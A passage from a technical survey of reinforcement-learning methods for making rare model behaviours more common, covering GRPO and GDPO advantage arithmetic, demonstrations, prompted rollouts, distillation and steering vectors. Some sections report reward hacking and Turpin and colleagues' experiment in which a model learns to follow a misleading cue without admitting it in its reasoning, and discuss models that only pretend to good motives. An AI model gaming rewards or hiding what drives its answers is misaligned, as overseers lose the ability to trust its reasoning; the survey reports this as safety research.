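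*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. Other things being equal, the bound doubles when the variance of the rewards halves. The updates are therefore noisiest for prompts whose rewards vary least, which are also the prompts the model can learn least from.

Gwak and Ritter's experiment shows how hard it is to tell a useful bonus from mere variation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without reference answers, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. Among rollouts with that answer, one of their bonuses favoured those whose uncertainty followed a particular pattern over the response. The bonus could change the reward by at most 0.05 in either direction, but when all eight rollouts in a group agreed, it alone determined the advantages.

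Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without the bonus, 27.6% with it, and 26.0% when random numbers replaced the scores. The confidence interval for the difference between the designed bonus and the random one includes zero. Both bonuses reached 68.0% on a test of judging whether answers are correct, compared with 66.8% without a bonus. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding any variation to groups that would otherwise provide no signal. Gwak and Ritter also point out that clipping and the KL penalty affect how much the model changes, so a full-sized advantage does not guarantee a full-sized change.

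The same cancellation occurs when every answer is wrong. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correct answers and for generating many tokens at once. They warn that the speed reward dominates in all-wrong groups and often leads to reward hacking. They keep a group only if it has at least one correct answer and its speeds differ by a minimum amount. A developer could similarly drop the bonus in groups where the behaviour scores differ by less than the judge's usual noise.

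### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing the rewards before adding them. It starts with an example of a group of two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same even if the second rollout earns both rewards.

Their algorithm has three steps:

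1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the weight of its reward, and add them up for each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Before the last step, a rollout that earns both rewards now gets +1.41 instead of +0.71. In Liu and colleagues' second example, two rollouts earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so all three total 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the normalized values of the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be nonzero.

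In the earlier example, GDPO at equal weight gives correctness and behaviour the same influence without anyone having to calculate 16.7, and it adjusts as the spread changes. It therefore amplifies the judge's noise just as much as using 16.7 would, and still gives negative advantages to correct rollouts with low behaviour scores.

GDPO prevents the weight from cancelling when every answer is correct. It applies the weight after normalizing, so a weight of 0.1 produces advantages of about ±0.1 in an all-correct group before the batch step, compared with ±1 for correctness in an evenly mixed group. At equal weights, however, a one-point difference in style still counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

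Splitting a behaviour into several rewards can also change how much it counts relative to the main reward. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that under GDPO, positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence on the sum. If four features of expert style rise and fall together, and each has the same weight as correctness, style in effect has four times the weight of correctness.

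### Mixed results in experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the last two, they also rewarded the model for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens. For programming, the model earned this length reward only if its code passed every test.

| Task and model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
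| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Over the length limit | 83.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The format result is the most relevant to rare behaviours. The model rarely produced the required format before training, yet ordinary GRPO raised its rate to 76.3%, and separate normalization added only four percentage points. Removing the division by the standard deviation, a simpler way to avoid magnifying small differences, left the correct-format rate at 0%, possibly because the division gives full-sized updates to groups in which only the format varies. Without it, those groups have little influence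 compared with a correctness reward that runs from −3 to +3. Magnifying the secondary reward can therefore help when the differences in it are real.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from GDPO in *CorrGRPO*, where they trained four sizes of a coding model with seven rewards. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Their own method scored higher than both at every size. It leaves the total reward unchanged and divides by a number that depends on the correlations between the rewards instead of their variances. When only one reward varies, that number is 1, so a trivial difference in style would produce a trivial advantage. But the method doesn't change the ratio between the correctness reward and the bonus, so a bonus that correctness drowns out in a mixed group would still be drowned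 out.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, report a much worse outcome after training two models for accuracy and short responses. With GDPO, average accuracy on mathematics was 13.4% for the smaller model and 14.7% for the larger, compared with 39.0% and 46.3% when they simply added the rewards. Nearly all of the GDPO models' responses met the length limit. A version that normalized the rewards separately but left out the batch step reached 38.8% and 45.4%, so separate normalization alone does not explain the collapse. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that the batch step made training more stable.

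*What Broke & Why* reports four failed GDPO runs. It attributes the first failure to five separately normalized rewards diluting the correctness signal, and recommends giving secondary rewards only for correct answers. At least one of the other three runs failed partly because it ran out of memory, so those three are weaker evidence against the method.

Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit on AIME. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

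### One expert explanation in a group of eight

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, four are correct and one gives an expert explanation, which earns a yes-or-no bonus with the same weight as correctness. The advantages below leave out GDPO's batch step, which rescales every group in the batch by the same factor.

| Rollout | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| **If the expert explanation is correct** | | |
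| Expert, correct | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| Plain, correct | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Plain, wrong | −0.90 | −1.38 |
| **If the expert explanation is wrong** | | |
| Expert, wrong | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Plain, correct | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Plain, wrong | −1.29 | −1.38 |

GDPO nearly doubles the reinforcement of a correct expert explanation. It also reinforces a wrong expert explanation more than twice as strongly as a correct plain one, and a false positive from the judge would get the same extra weight. Giving the bonus only for correct answers fixes the problem with wrong expert explanations.

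Yan and colleagues' rule would also work well here. Correct explanations would get +1 in the expert style and 0 in the plain style, while wrong explanations would get 0 in the expert style and −1 in the plain style. Training would favour the expert style without directly making wrong answers more likely.

GDPO's batch step can increase advantages further when rewards vary within only a few groups. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, for a single reward, if only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch vary, the step multiplies their advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. With a bonus as the only reward and one varying group in 64, the factor is 8, and the lone expert explanation's advantage rises from 2.65 to about 21. When correctness varies in most groups, as it usually would, the factor is close to 1.

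With graded scores, separate normalization also turns small differences between plain explanations into full-sized advantages in groups that contain no expert explanation. This helps only if those differences lead towards the expert style. With a yes-or-no bonus, the normalized bonus in such groups is zero. In the earlier example run with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, GDPO could therefore make better use of the five or so groups that contain the behaviour, but the bonus would still contribute nothing to training in the rest.

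## Raising the base rate with demonstrations and prompts

A developer can also use text alone to make the behaviour appear in more groups. One way is to fine-tune the model on written examples before reinforcement learning. The other is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt while the model generates rollouts, then train the model to show it unasked.

### Why demonstrations work at a low base rate

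Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses that a person or another model wrote. The behaviour therefore doesn't have to appear in the model's own samples first. Earlier, the expected push of a bonus $b$ on the log-odds of a behaviour with probability $p$ was $bp(1-p)$. If a share $q$ of the examples show the behaviour, the push from SFT is

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

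When every example shows the behaviour and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, training on demonstrations initially raises the log-odds of the behaviour at a rate of almost 1, compared with 0.0001 for a bonus of 1. With smooth training, the behaviour would reach 50% in about 10 units of time with demonstrations, compared with 10,017 with the bonus. From a base rate of one in a million, demonstrations would take about 15.

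SFT also trains the model to copy everything else in the examples, including their errors. Developers therefore often use a short round of SFT to make a behaviour appear, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when the behaviour is useful.

### Priming a model with reasoning habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this recipe in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Two models of similar size were about equally poor at it before training. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

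Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. With placeholder text of the same length, Llama still scored 30–35%, so longer responses alone cannot explain the gain.

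Training rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, format, but not the habits. The habits became more common only where they helped. When the examples showed four habits at once, training strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target faded. A reward for accuracy would not reinforce an expert style that doesn't make answers more accurate, so the developer would still need a bonus to keep that style after demonstrations had introduced it.

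Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) varied how many of the examples contain the behaviour. In *Behavior Injection*, they added three habits to worked solutions to synthetic reasoning problems. The first was to compute intermediate results explicitly at every step. With a probability of 0.1, they also inserted a passage gathering the relevant facts, or one in which the solver tries to work out a quantity too early, realises that it isn't solvable yet and backtracks. They then fine-tuned small models on the original or altered solutions and trained them with GRPO, again rewarding only correct answers.

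| Task and model | Ordinary examples: after SFT | After GRPO | Altered examples: after SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.2% | 46.2% | 44.8% | 91.4% |
| iGSM, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 57.2% | 59.2% | 89.6% |
| iGSM, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| PromptBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 2.2% | 55.2% |
| PromptBench, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.6% | 27.8% | 6.0% | 47.6% |

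On PromptBench, the altered examples made the models worse at first and much better after reinforcement learning. Accuracy right after SFT is therefore a poor guide to which model will learn more.

The share of examples with the inserted passages mattered little, as long as it was above zero. This fits the sampling arithmetic, since a behaviour that appears in one response in ten appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight responses. However, the tasks were artificial, and a program could insert the passages in the right places, which no existing program can do for expert explanations.

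### Fine-tuning a model to admit what influenced it

A safety experiment provides the clearest base rates before and after each stage. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. They wanted the model's written reasoning to mention any influence the cue had on its answer.

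The researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet to edit the model's reasoning so that it acknowledged the cue, then fine-tuned the model on the edited reasoning, which covered two kinds of cue. They fine-tuned a second version to ignore cues. They then trained all versions with GRPO, using a deliberately faulty reward given for the cued wrong answer on 90% of the prompts. The figures below are averages over kinds of cue not used in fine-tuning.

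| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Admits the cue's influence, before GRPO | After GRPO | Follows the cue without admitting it, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To admit the influence | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |

Admissions rose from 43% to 94% even though no reward term targeted them. This is likely because a response that discusses the cue usually goes on to give the cued answer, so rewarding that answer also reinforced the admission. Without fine-tuning, admissions were probably too rare to be reinforced this way, and the model learned to follow the cue without admitting it.

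Demonstrations of ignoring cues first cut the cues' influence from 10% to 2.5%. GRPO then raised it to over 99%, because the model now lost reward when it ignored the cue. Later training can almost completely erase a demonstrated behaviour when the new reward conflicts with it.

The admissions also had side effects. Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 73% to 70% during fine-tuning. After GRPO it was 63%, compared with 65% for the model that skipped fine-tuning. By the end, the model mentioned the cue almost every time, and its admissions had become vaguer about what it would otherwise have answered.

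### Fine-tuning without losing other responses

SFT can also remove good responses that the model used to produce. Malladi and colleagues designed TailSFT to limit this. Before training, it records the model's loss on each example, which is higher when the model assigns the example a lower probability. At each training step, it skips the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen most from the recorded value, so that training concentrates on those the model has not yet learned.

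Compared with standard SFT on OLMo-3 7B, the method raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The largest gain was from 24.2% to 41.0%, on a test of predicting what code outputs. Single-attempt accuracy did not change consistently.

The benefit carried over to reinforcement learning. After SFT on one set of programming examples, the TailSFT model solved 51.4% of the problems in MBPP+, a coding benchmark, on a single attempt, while the standard model solved 53.0%. After GRPO, the TailSFT model solved 73.5% and the standard model 69.6%. The TailSFT model also finished 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points ahead in the other four comparisons.

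A developer who wants a rare style to spread should use examples that all show it. The target in Malladi and colleagues' proof keeps the original model's proportions among good responses, so if "good" means correct, expert explanations would stay as rare among correct answers as they were before. In a mixed set, the filter might even drop the expert examples early, because their loss starts high and has far to fall.

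### Asking for the behaviour, then removing the request

Many behaviours need no outside examples, because the model shows them when asked. The developer can use this during reinforcement learning:

1. Add a request $h$ to the prompt $x$, such as an instruction to explain the solution to a specialist.
2. Let the model write a group of rollouts, and record the probability of each token given both prompt and request.
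3. Score the rollouts as usual.
4. Delete the request, so that each response follows the original prompt alone.
5. Update the model's probabilities for those responses given only the original prompt.

The samples now come from $\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x,h)$, the prompted model before the update, while the update changes $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, the unprompted one. The training is therefore off-policy. The standard correction is an *importance weight*, which multiplies each sample's contribution by

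$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,h)}$$

Responses get less weight if the request made them more common and more weight if it made them rarer. The weighted averages then equal, in expectation, the averages over samples from the unprompted model. Suppose the request raises the rate of expert explanations from 0.01% to 50% and changes nothing else.

| Response | Rate without the request | Rate with it | Weight |
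|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Plain | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |

Half the rollouts are now expert explanations, but each has only 1/5000 the weight of a normal sample. The expected push on the log-odds is still $bp(1-p)$, or 0.0001 times the bonus, as it was without the request. The correction makes the signal reliable, because nearly every group now contains the behaviour, but it doesn't make the signal stronger on average.

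Dropping the weights makes the push much stronger. If the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and otherwise treats the prompted rollouts as ordinary samples, the push is $q(1-q)b$, where $q$ is the prompted rate. At $q = 0.5$ this is $0.25b$, or 2,500 times as much. But the update no longer follows the gradient of the unprompted model's expected reward. It resembles SFT on the better prompted responses, and can teach the model other habits that the request also produced.

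In practice, GRPO applies the ratio to each token separately, which is a compromise. In the earlier example, the expert style depended on two tokens with a 1% chance each. A request that raises both chances to 71% gives each of these tokens a weight of 0.014 and leaves the other tokens' weights near 1. This shrinks each of the two tokens' contributions by a factor of about 70, instead of the 5,000 that a single ratio for the whole response would give.

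### What happened in experiments with hints

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) used this correction in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*. When every ordinary rollout for a mathematics problem failed, their algorithm generated an equal number with a hint in the prompt. GPT-4o had written the hints from human solutions, and they gave a general direction without the steps. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, tested without hints.

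| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| SFT on human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| GRPO, hints when all rollouts fail | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO, hints on every rollout | 41.0% | 60.0% |

The human solutions came from a different distribution than the model's own, and imitating them reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts. Hints helped a little when the algorithm used them sparingly but did serious harm when it always used them. With longer responses, the gain on a single attempt was 0.3 percentage points for the 7B model and 3.4 for a 32B model.

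Nath and colleagues also derive the first-order benefit of the hinted rollouts in one update. For a prompt with an unhinted success rate of $p$ and $k$ ordinary rollouts, it is proportional to

$$(1-p)^k\,\bar A\,p$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the hinted rollouts. The first factor favours hard problems, but the last makes the benefit vanish as $p$ approaches zero, for the same reason as in the expert example. When they divided by the old model's probability *without* the hint, which makes the ratio start near 1 and removes most of the correction, training became unstable. GRPO's usual clipping of the ratio also made training diverge after about 50 steps, so they removed it.

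Other papers handle the trade-off differently. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason with images, uses the same ratio as Nath and colleagues but keeps the clipping. *ADHint* (2025) starts rollouts with part of a teacher's solution and sets the old probability of those tokens to 1. Each of those tokens is then weighted by its current probability, so the ones the model finds least likely count least in training. *R³L* (2026) has a model retry a failed attempt with guidance, then reinforces the successful retry with the guidance removed. Its stated gradient includes no such ratio. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the risk by keeping a guided response only if it scores higher than every unguided one. For expert style, the equivalent would be to keep only prompted explanations that are correct and more expert than all the plain ones.

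*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the mismatch by keeping the hint in the prompt during the update and removing it only after training. That can work for mathematics, where a skill learned with a hint may carry over to problems without one. It is much less suited to teaching a style, because training would mostly teach the model to follow a request it already follows.

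### Learning from a prompted copy of the same model

A request in the prompt can also supply the training signal directly, without a reward. According to *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), Askell and colleagues introduced *context distillation* in 2021, which trains an unprompted model to match the output probabilities of a prompted one. In the newer *on-policy* form, the unprompted model, or student, writes the response. A prompted copy, the teacher, gives its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

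Distilling from a prompted teacher avoids the wait for a rare sample, because the teacher can favour an expert token that the student did not choose. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.71 and the student gives it 0.01, the push on the token's log-odds is $0.71-0.01=0.70$, the same formula as for SFT. The reverse divergence averages over the student's choices, and its push is only about 0.05 because it again contains the factor $p(1-p)$. With either divergence, even a prompted teacher may continue in the plain style after a plain opening.

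*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained four small models to behave without a system prompt as they did with one. The prompts were for answering medical questions and detecting harmful text. Training on the student's own responses worked better than training on the teacher's. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration*, which is closest to the developer's problem, gives the teacher a behavioural instruction and combines distillation with reinforcement learning for both teacher and student.

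Several papers from late 2026 question what the student learns from a teacher that has seen extra information. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found that simple behavioural instructions containing no task knowledge can produce substantial gains, and suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model less uncertain about its next token. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) calls such teachers "thinking switches". This is discouraging for developers who want to teach a model new facts, but those who want to change how it answers need little more than such a switch.

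### The case for designing what a model explores

All of these methods change which responses get scored. In their March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues argue that AI safety research should give this much more attention. They distinguish what a model does during training from why it does it. By motivations they mean general internal features that influence behaviour across many situations, and they make no claim about feelings.

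Riché and colleagues start from the fact that different motives can produce the same actions. A model that is kind and one that only pretends to be kind earn the same reward as long as they act alike, so training reinforces whichever motive the model happens to explore. A developer could influence which motive that is with prompts, filtering or steering, and training would put little pressure on the model to undo this, since both motives earn the same reward. Banning a high-reward action is harder, because the model earns more by finding a way around the ban. Riché and colleagues expect capability researchers to work on exploring actions anyway, but to care less about motives.

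The experiment by Turpin and colleagues fits this argument well, although they designed it for another purpose. Admitting the cue's influence didn't lower the reward, and this behaviour persisted and became more common. GRPO eliminated the behaviour of ignoring the cue, which did lower the reward. But the experiment measured what the model wrote about its reasons, and by the end the model mentioned the cue almost always, which suggests that these statements were not always accurate.

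Riché and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a model might learn to describe good intentions while something else drives its behaviour, much as people rationalise. They also concede that "motivation" may be only a human reading of patterns in actions, that actions may matter far more for how training generalises, and that heavy reinforcement learning could create goals outside the character the model usually plays. Filtering may not remove a trait either, since models can pick up traits from filtered data. As supporting evidence, they cite experiments in which a prompt that presented bad behaviour as acceptable or educational reduced the harm from training on it. They acknowledge that none of these experiments separates the effect of motives from that of actions. The weaker claim, that sampling determines which of several equally rewarded behaviours prevails, has much better support.

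### Behaviours that a request does not produce

Prompted rollouts and prompted teachers can pass on only behaviour that the prompt elicits. The prompt for the star networks already asked for the correct path, so asking more firmly would hardly have helped. A hint can add information, but someone has to know enough about the problem to write it.

It may also be hard to make a model resist influence by asking it to. Turpin and colleagues used one cue that presented a wrong answer as the model's own, then told it to reason without anchoring on that answer. Before any training, the model still followed the wrong answer in 30% of cases, averaged over this cue and one other. Training with a request to ignore hints could also teach the model to reject correct ones, much as rewarding any answer that differs from the hint would.

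The wording of the request also matters, and *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no single best context for a teacher. Before training, a developer can test a request with little compute by sampling a few hundred prompted responses and having the judge score them. If none of 300 responses shows the behaviour, its prompted rate is probably below 1%, and the request is of little use. The developer would then need demonstrations from another source or a way to change the model's activations directly.

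## How steering produces samples of the rare behaviour

Steering adds numbers to the model's activations as the model generates text, so it does not depend on the model following a written instruction. The developer first has to find numbers that correspond to the behaviour, then decide how to train on the steered responses.

### Building a steering vector

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long, and each layer adds to that list before passing it on. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The usual way to find one starts with pairs of responses to the same question that differ in one behaviour, such as an expert and a beginner's explanation of the same solution. The developer runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

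$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\ell}(x_i,y_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\ell}(x_i,y_i^{-})$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the responses with and without the behaviour, and $h^{\ell}$ is a summary of a response's activations at layer $\ell$, such as their average over its tokens.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. On an algebra question, the expert version gives (5, 2) and the beginner's version gives (3, 2). On a geometry question, they give (1, 7) and (−1, 6). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1), so the vector is their average, (2, 0.5). The activations differ greatly between the two questions, but subtracting two versions of an answer to the same question cancels most of that difference. Any other consistent difference between the versions stays in the vector. If the expert versions are always shorter, for example, the vector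 will also encode brevity.

To steer, the developer adds a multiple of the vector at the chosen layer for every token the model writes:

$$\tilde h^{\ell} = h^{\ell} + c\,v^{\ell}$$

The steering coefficient $c$ sets the strength. A positive coefficient pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it.

### How VSPO builds its vector

Zhang and colleagues use 200 pairs for each behaviour in Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO). For expert style, Qwen3-4B first answers training questions from MMLU-Pro, with up to five attempts at each, and they keep only correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrites each answer once for experts and once for beginners. A pair stays in the set if both versions are still correct and their style scores are far enough apart, at least 70 for the expert version and at most 30 for the other. (One caption in the paper gives the second limit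 as 20.)

In each pair for misleading hints, one version checks the suggested answer, rejects it and solves the problem independently, while the other accepts the suggestion and argues for it. The filter keeps only pairs in which the first version is right and the second is wrong, so every suggestion in the set is wrong. The resulting vector might therefore encode disagreeing with the user as much as thinking independently. Rewarding any answer that differs from the hint carries the same risk.

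Zhang and colleagues compute a vector at every layer, test each one, and select the layer whose vector most improves the behaviour score while preserving accuracy. They then rescale the vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves the score roughly to the end of its observed range. The vector stays fixed throughout training. Fewer than 200 pairs might be enough, since the expertise score levels off earlier, though the paper gives that point as 20 to 50 pairs in one place and 100 to 150 in another.

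### One round of training

Each round of VSPO changes the ordinary GRPO loop in two places, the sampling and the reward.

1. For each prompt, the current model writes one rollout at each of several coefficients, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
2. A program checks each answer, and the rollout's reward is $x + \alpha c$, where $x$ is the main reward, $\alpha$ a weight and $c$ the coefficient.
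3. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages within the group, as usual.
4. It removes the steering, works out how probable each token is for the unsteered model, and updates that model.

The finished model runs without the vector. The table shows one group with $\alpha$ at 1, in which three of the five answers are correct. The rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

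| Coefficient | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Yes | 0.70 | +0.21 |
| −0.15 | No | −0.15 | −1.58 |
| 0 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.84 |
| 0.15 | Yes | 1.15 | +1.16 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.30 | −0.63 |

Training most reinforces the correct rollout steered at strength 0.15. The rollout at 0.3 was steered hardest towards expert style, but its answer is wrong, so training makes it less likely. With these coefficients, any correct rollout gets a higher reward than any wrong one if $\alpha$ is below 1.67.

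If all five answers are correct, the weight $\alpha$ cancels for the reason Gwak and Ritter gave, and the advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Every group therefore provides a signal, whereas in ordinary GRPO the many groups with equal rewards provide none. The advantages are the same when all five answers are wrong, so training then reinforces wrong answers in the expert style. A developer could prevent this by rewarding the coefficient only when the answer is correct.

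### The reward depends on the coefficient, not on the text

VSPO's reward doesn't measure expert style, so a rollout steered at strength 0.3 receives $0.3\alpha$ even if its text is as plain as the unsteered rollout's.

This has several advantages over a judge. The earlier example run would need 51,200 judge scores for a bonus, whereas VSPO needs none during training. Zhang and colleagues estimate that building the vector takes about as much compute as one training step with a large model in the loop. The reward also has no scoring noise, and the model cannot raise it by writing differently, because the coefficient is chosen before the model writes anything. The spread of the behaviour reward also does not depend on how varied the model's style is. The five coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the judge's scores in the earlier example. If the behaviour and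 correctness rewards have equal weight and half the answers are correct, the behaviour reward accounts for 15% of the variance in the total reward, compared with 0.4% when using the judge.

The expected push on the behaviour shows why this helps when the base rate is low. Take a group in which all answers are correct, and let $q(c)$ be the share of rollouts at coefficient $c$ that show the behaviour. The push on its log-odds is

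$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g\,q(c_g)$$

where $G$ is the group size and $A_g$ the advantage of rollout $g$. The unsteered probability $p$ has dropped out, because the advantages sum to zero. Suppose the behaviour appears in 0.01% of rollouts without steering and no more often at negative coefficients, but in 20% at 0.15 and 60% at 0.3. The push is then about 0.20. With a yes-or-no bonus and ordinary groups of five, it would be about 0.0002, or 1,000 times weaker.

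The same formula applies to every other trait the vector affects. If steering at 0.3 also makes 60% of explanations leave out a caveat that the model would normally include, training reinforces the omission as strongly as it reinforces the expert style. The main reward counteracts only traits that lower accuracy. If the vector has no effect on a prompt, the advantages for that prompt are effectively a random bonus.

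The coefficient also sets a shift relative to the current model, so VSPO keeps rewarding movement in the same direction however expert the model has already become. A judge's score, by contrast, stops rising when explanations reach the top of the scale. Under VSPO, the movement has to be stopped by falling accuracy, the KL penalty or the end of the run. Zhang and colleagues recommend small coefficients because small shifts can add up over repeated rounds.

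### The update does not correct for steering

In VSPO the steered model does the sampling, but GRPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities uses the unsteered model in both places:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\text{token}\mid \text{text so far})}$$

The ratio starts at 1 for every token, so the update treats steered rollouts as if the ordinary model had written them. Zhang and colleagues call the rollouts on-policy because the model's own weights produce them, but they are off-policy by the usual definition because adding the vector changes the distribution they are sampled from.

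As with prompted rollouts, leaving out the importance weights keeps the training signal for the rare behaviour strong, but it can also teach the model other habits caused by the steering.

Nath and colleagues found training unstable when they used a similar ratio for hinted rollouts. Steering may cause less instability, because Zhang and colleagues found that the original model assigns higher probability to steered text than to prompted or rewritten text, and a coefficient of 0.3 is modest on their scale. But a vector strong enough to make a nearly absent behaviour common must make some token probabilities very different from the original model's.

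### Learning directions from the model's own answers

*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, October 2026) uses steering for a different purpose, which is to get the model to try more varied routes to a correct answer. It also makes the opposite choice on both points, rewarding only correctness and using no teacher.

The steering directions come from rollouts already scored during training. When a problem has both correct and incorrect rollouts, the algorithm randomly pairs correct ones with incorrect ones, runs them through the unsteered model again and takes the difference between each pair's activations. It sorts the differences from all problems into three clusters and averages each cluster to get a direction. As training continues, it recomputes the directions and blends them with the old ones. It then generates eight rollouts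 for each problem, two without steering and two steered along each direction.

Zeng and colleagues also correct for the steering. They multiply each token's contribution by

$$w = \min\left(M,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}{\tilde\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}\right)$$

where $\tilde\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the steered model and $M$ is a cap that keeps a few tokens from dominating the update. If steering raises a token's probability from 1% to 50%, the weight is 0.02. If steering lowers it from 50% to 10%, the weight would be 5, but a cap of 2 would hold it there. The cap only limits large weights, so tokens that steering made common still count for much less than they do in VSPO. That would be a serious handicap for teaching a rare style. It is less of one here, because a new route to a solution may consist mostly of tokens that the ordinary model finds quite likely.

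Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 4.87 percentage points higher than with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 1.87 points higher on Qwen3-8B-Base (50.83%, compared with 48.96%). The models were tested without steering. The researchers also trained the smaller model with altered directions.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.5% | 42.5% |
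| Three learned directions | 30.3% | 48.9% |
| The same, reversed | 27.9% | 45.2% |
| Three random directions | 27.8% | 45.6% |
| Directions from shuffled labels | 27.6% | 44.5% |
| One random direction, redrawn at each update | 26.7% | 41.6% |

Nearly half of the gain appears even when the directions point from correct answers towards incorrect ones. That part seems to come from varying the rollouts at all, and only the rest from steering towards correct answers. Using two learned directions instead of one raised the result from 28.1% to 29.6%, with the same share of steered rollouts.

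Steering barely raised accuracy, from 18.7% to 18.9% in the untrained model and from 25.5% to 25.8% in the GRPO-trained one. But it gave training more problems to learn from. When a vision-language model gave eight ordinary responses to each of 954 problems, at least one was correct on 54.1% of them. When the eight responses were spread over the steered and unsteered routes, this rose to 56.5%, or 23 more problems. The method also adds little time to each training step, 0.9% for the 1.7B model and 7.1% for the vision-language model.

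### Where the contrast comes from

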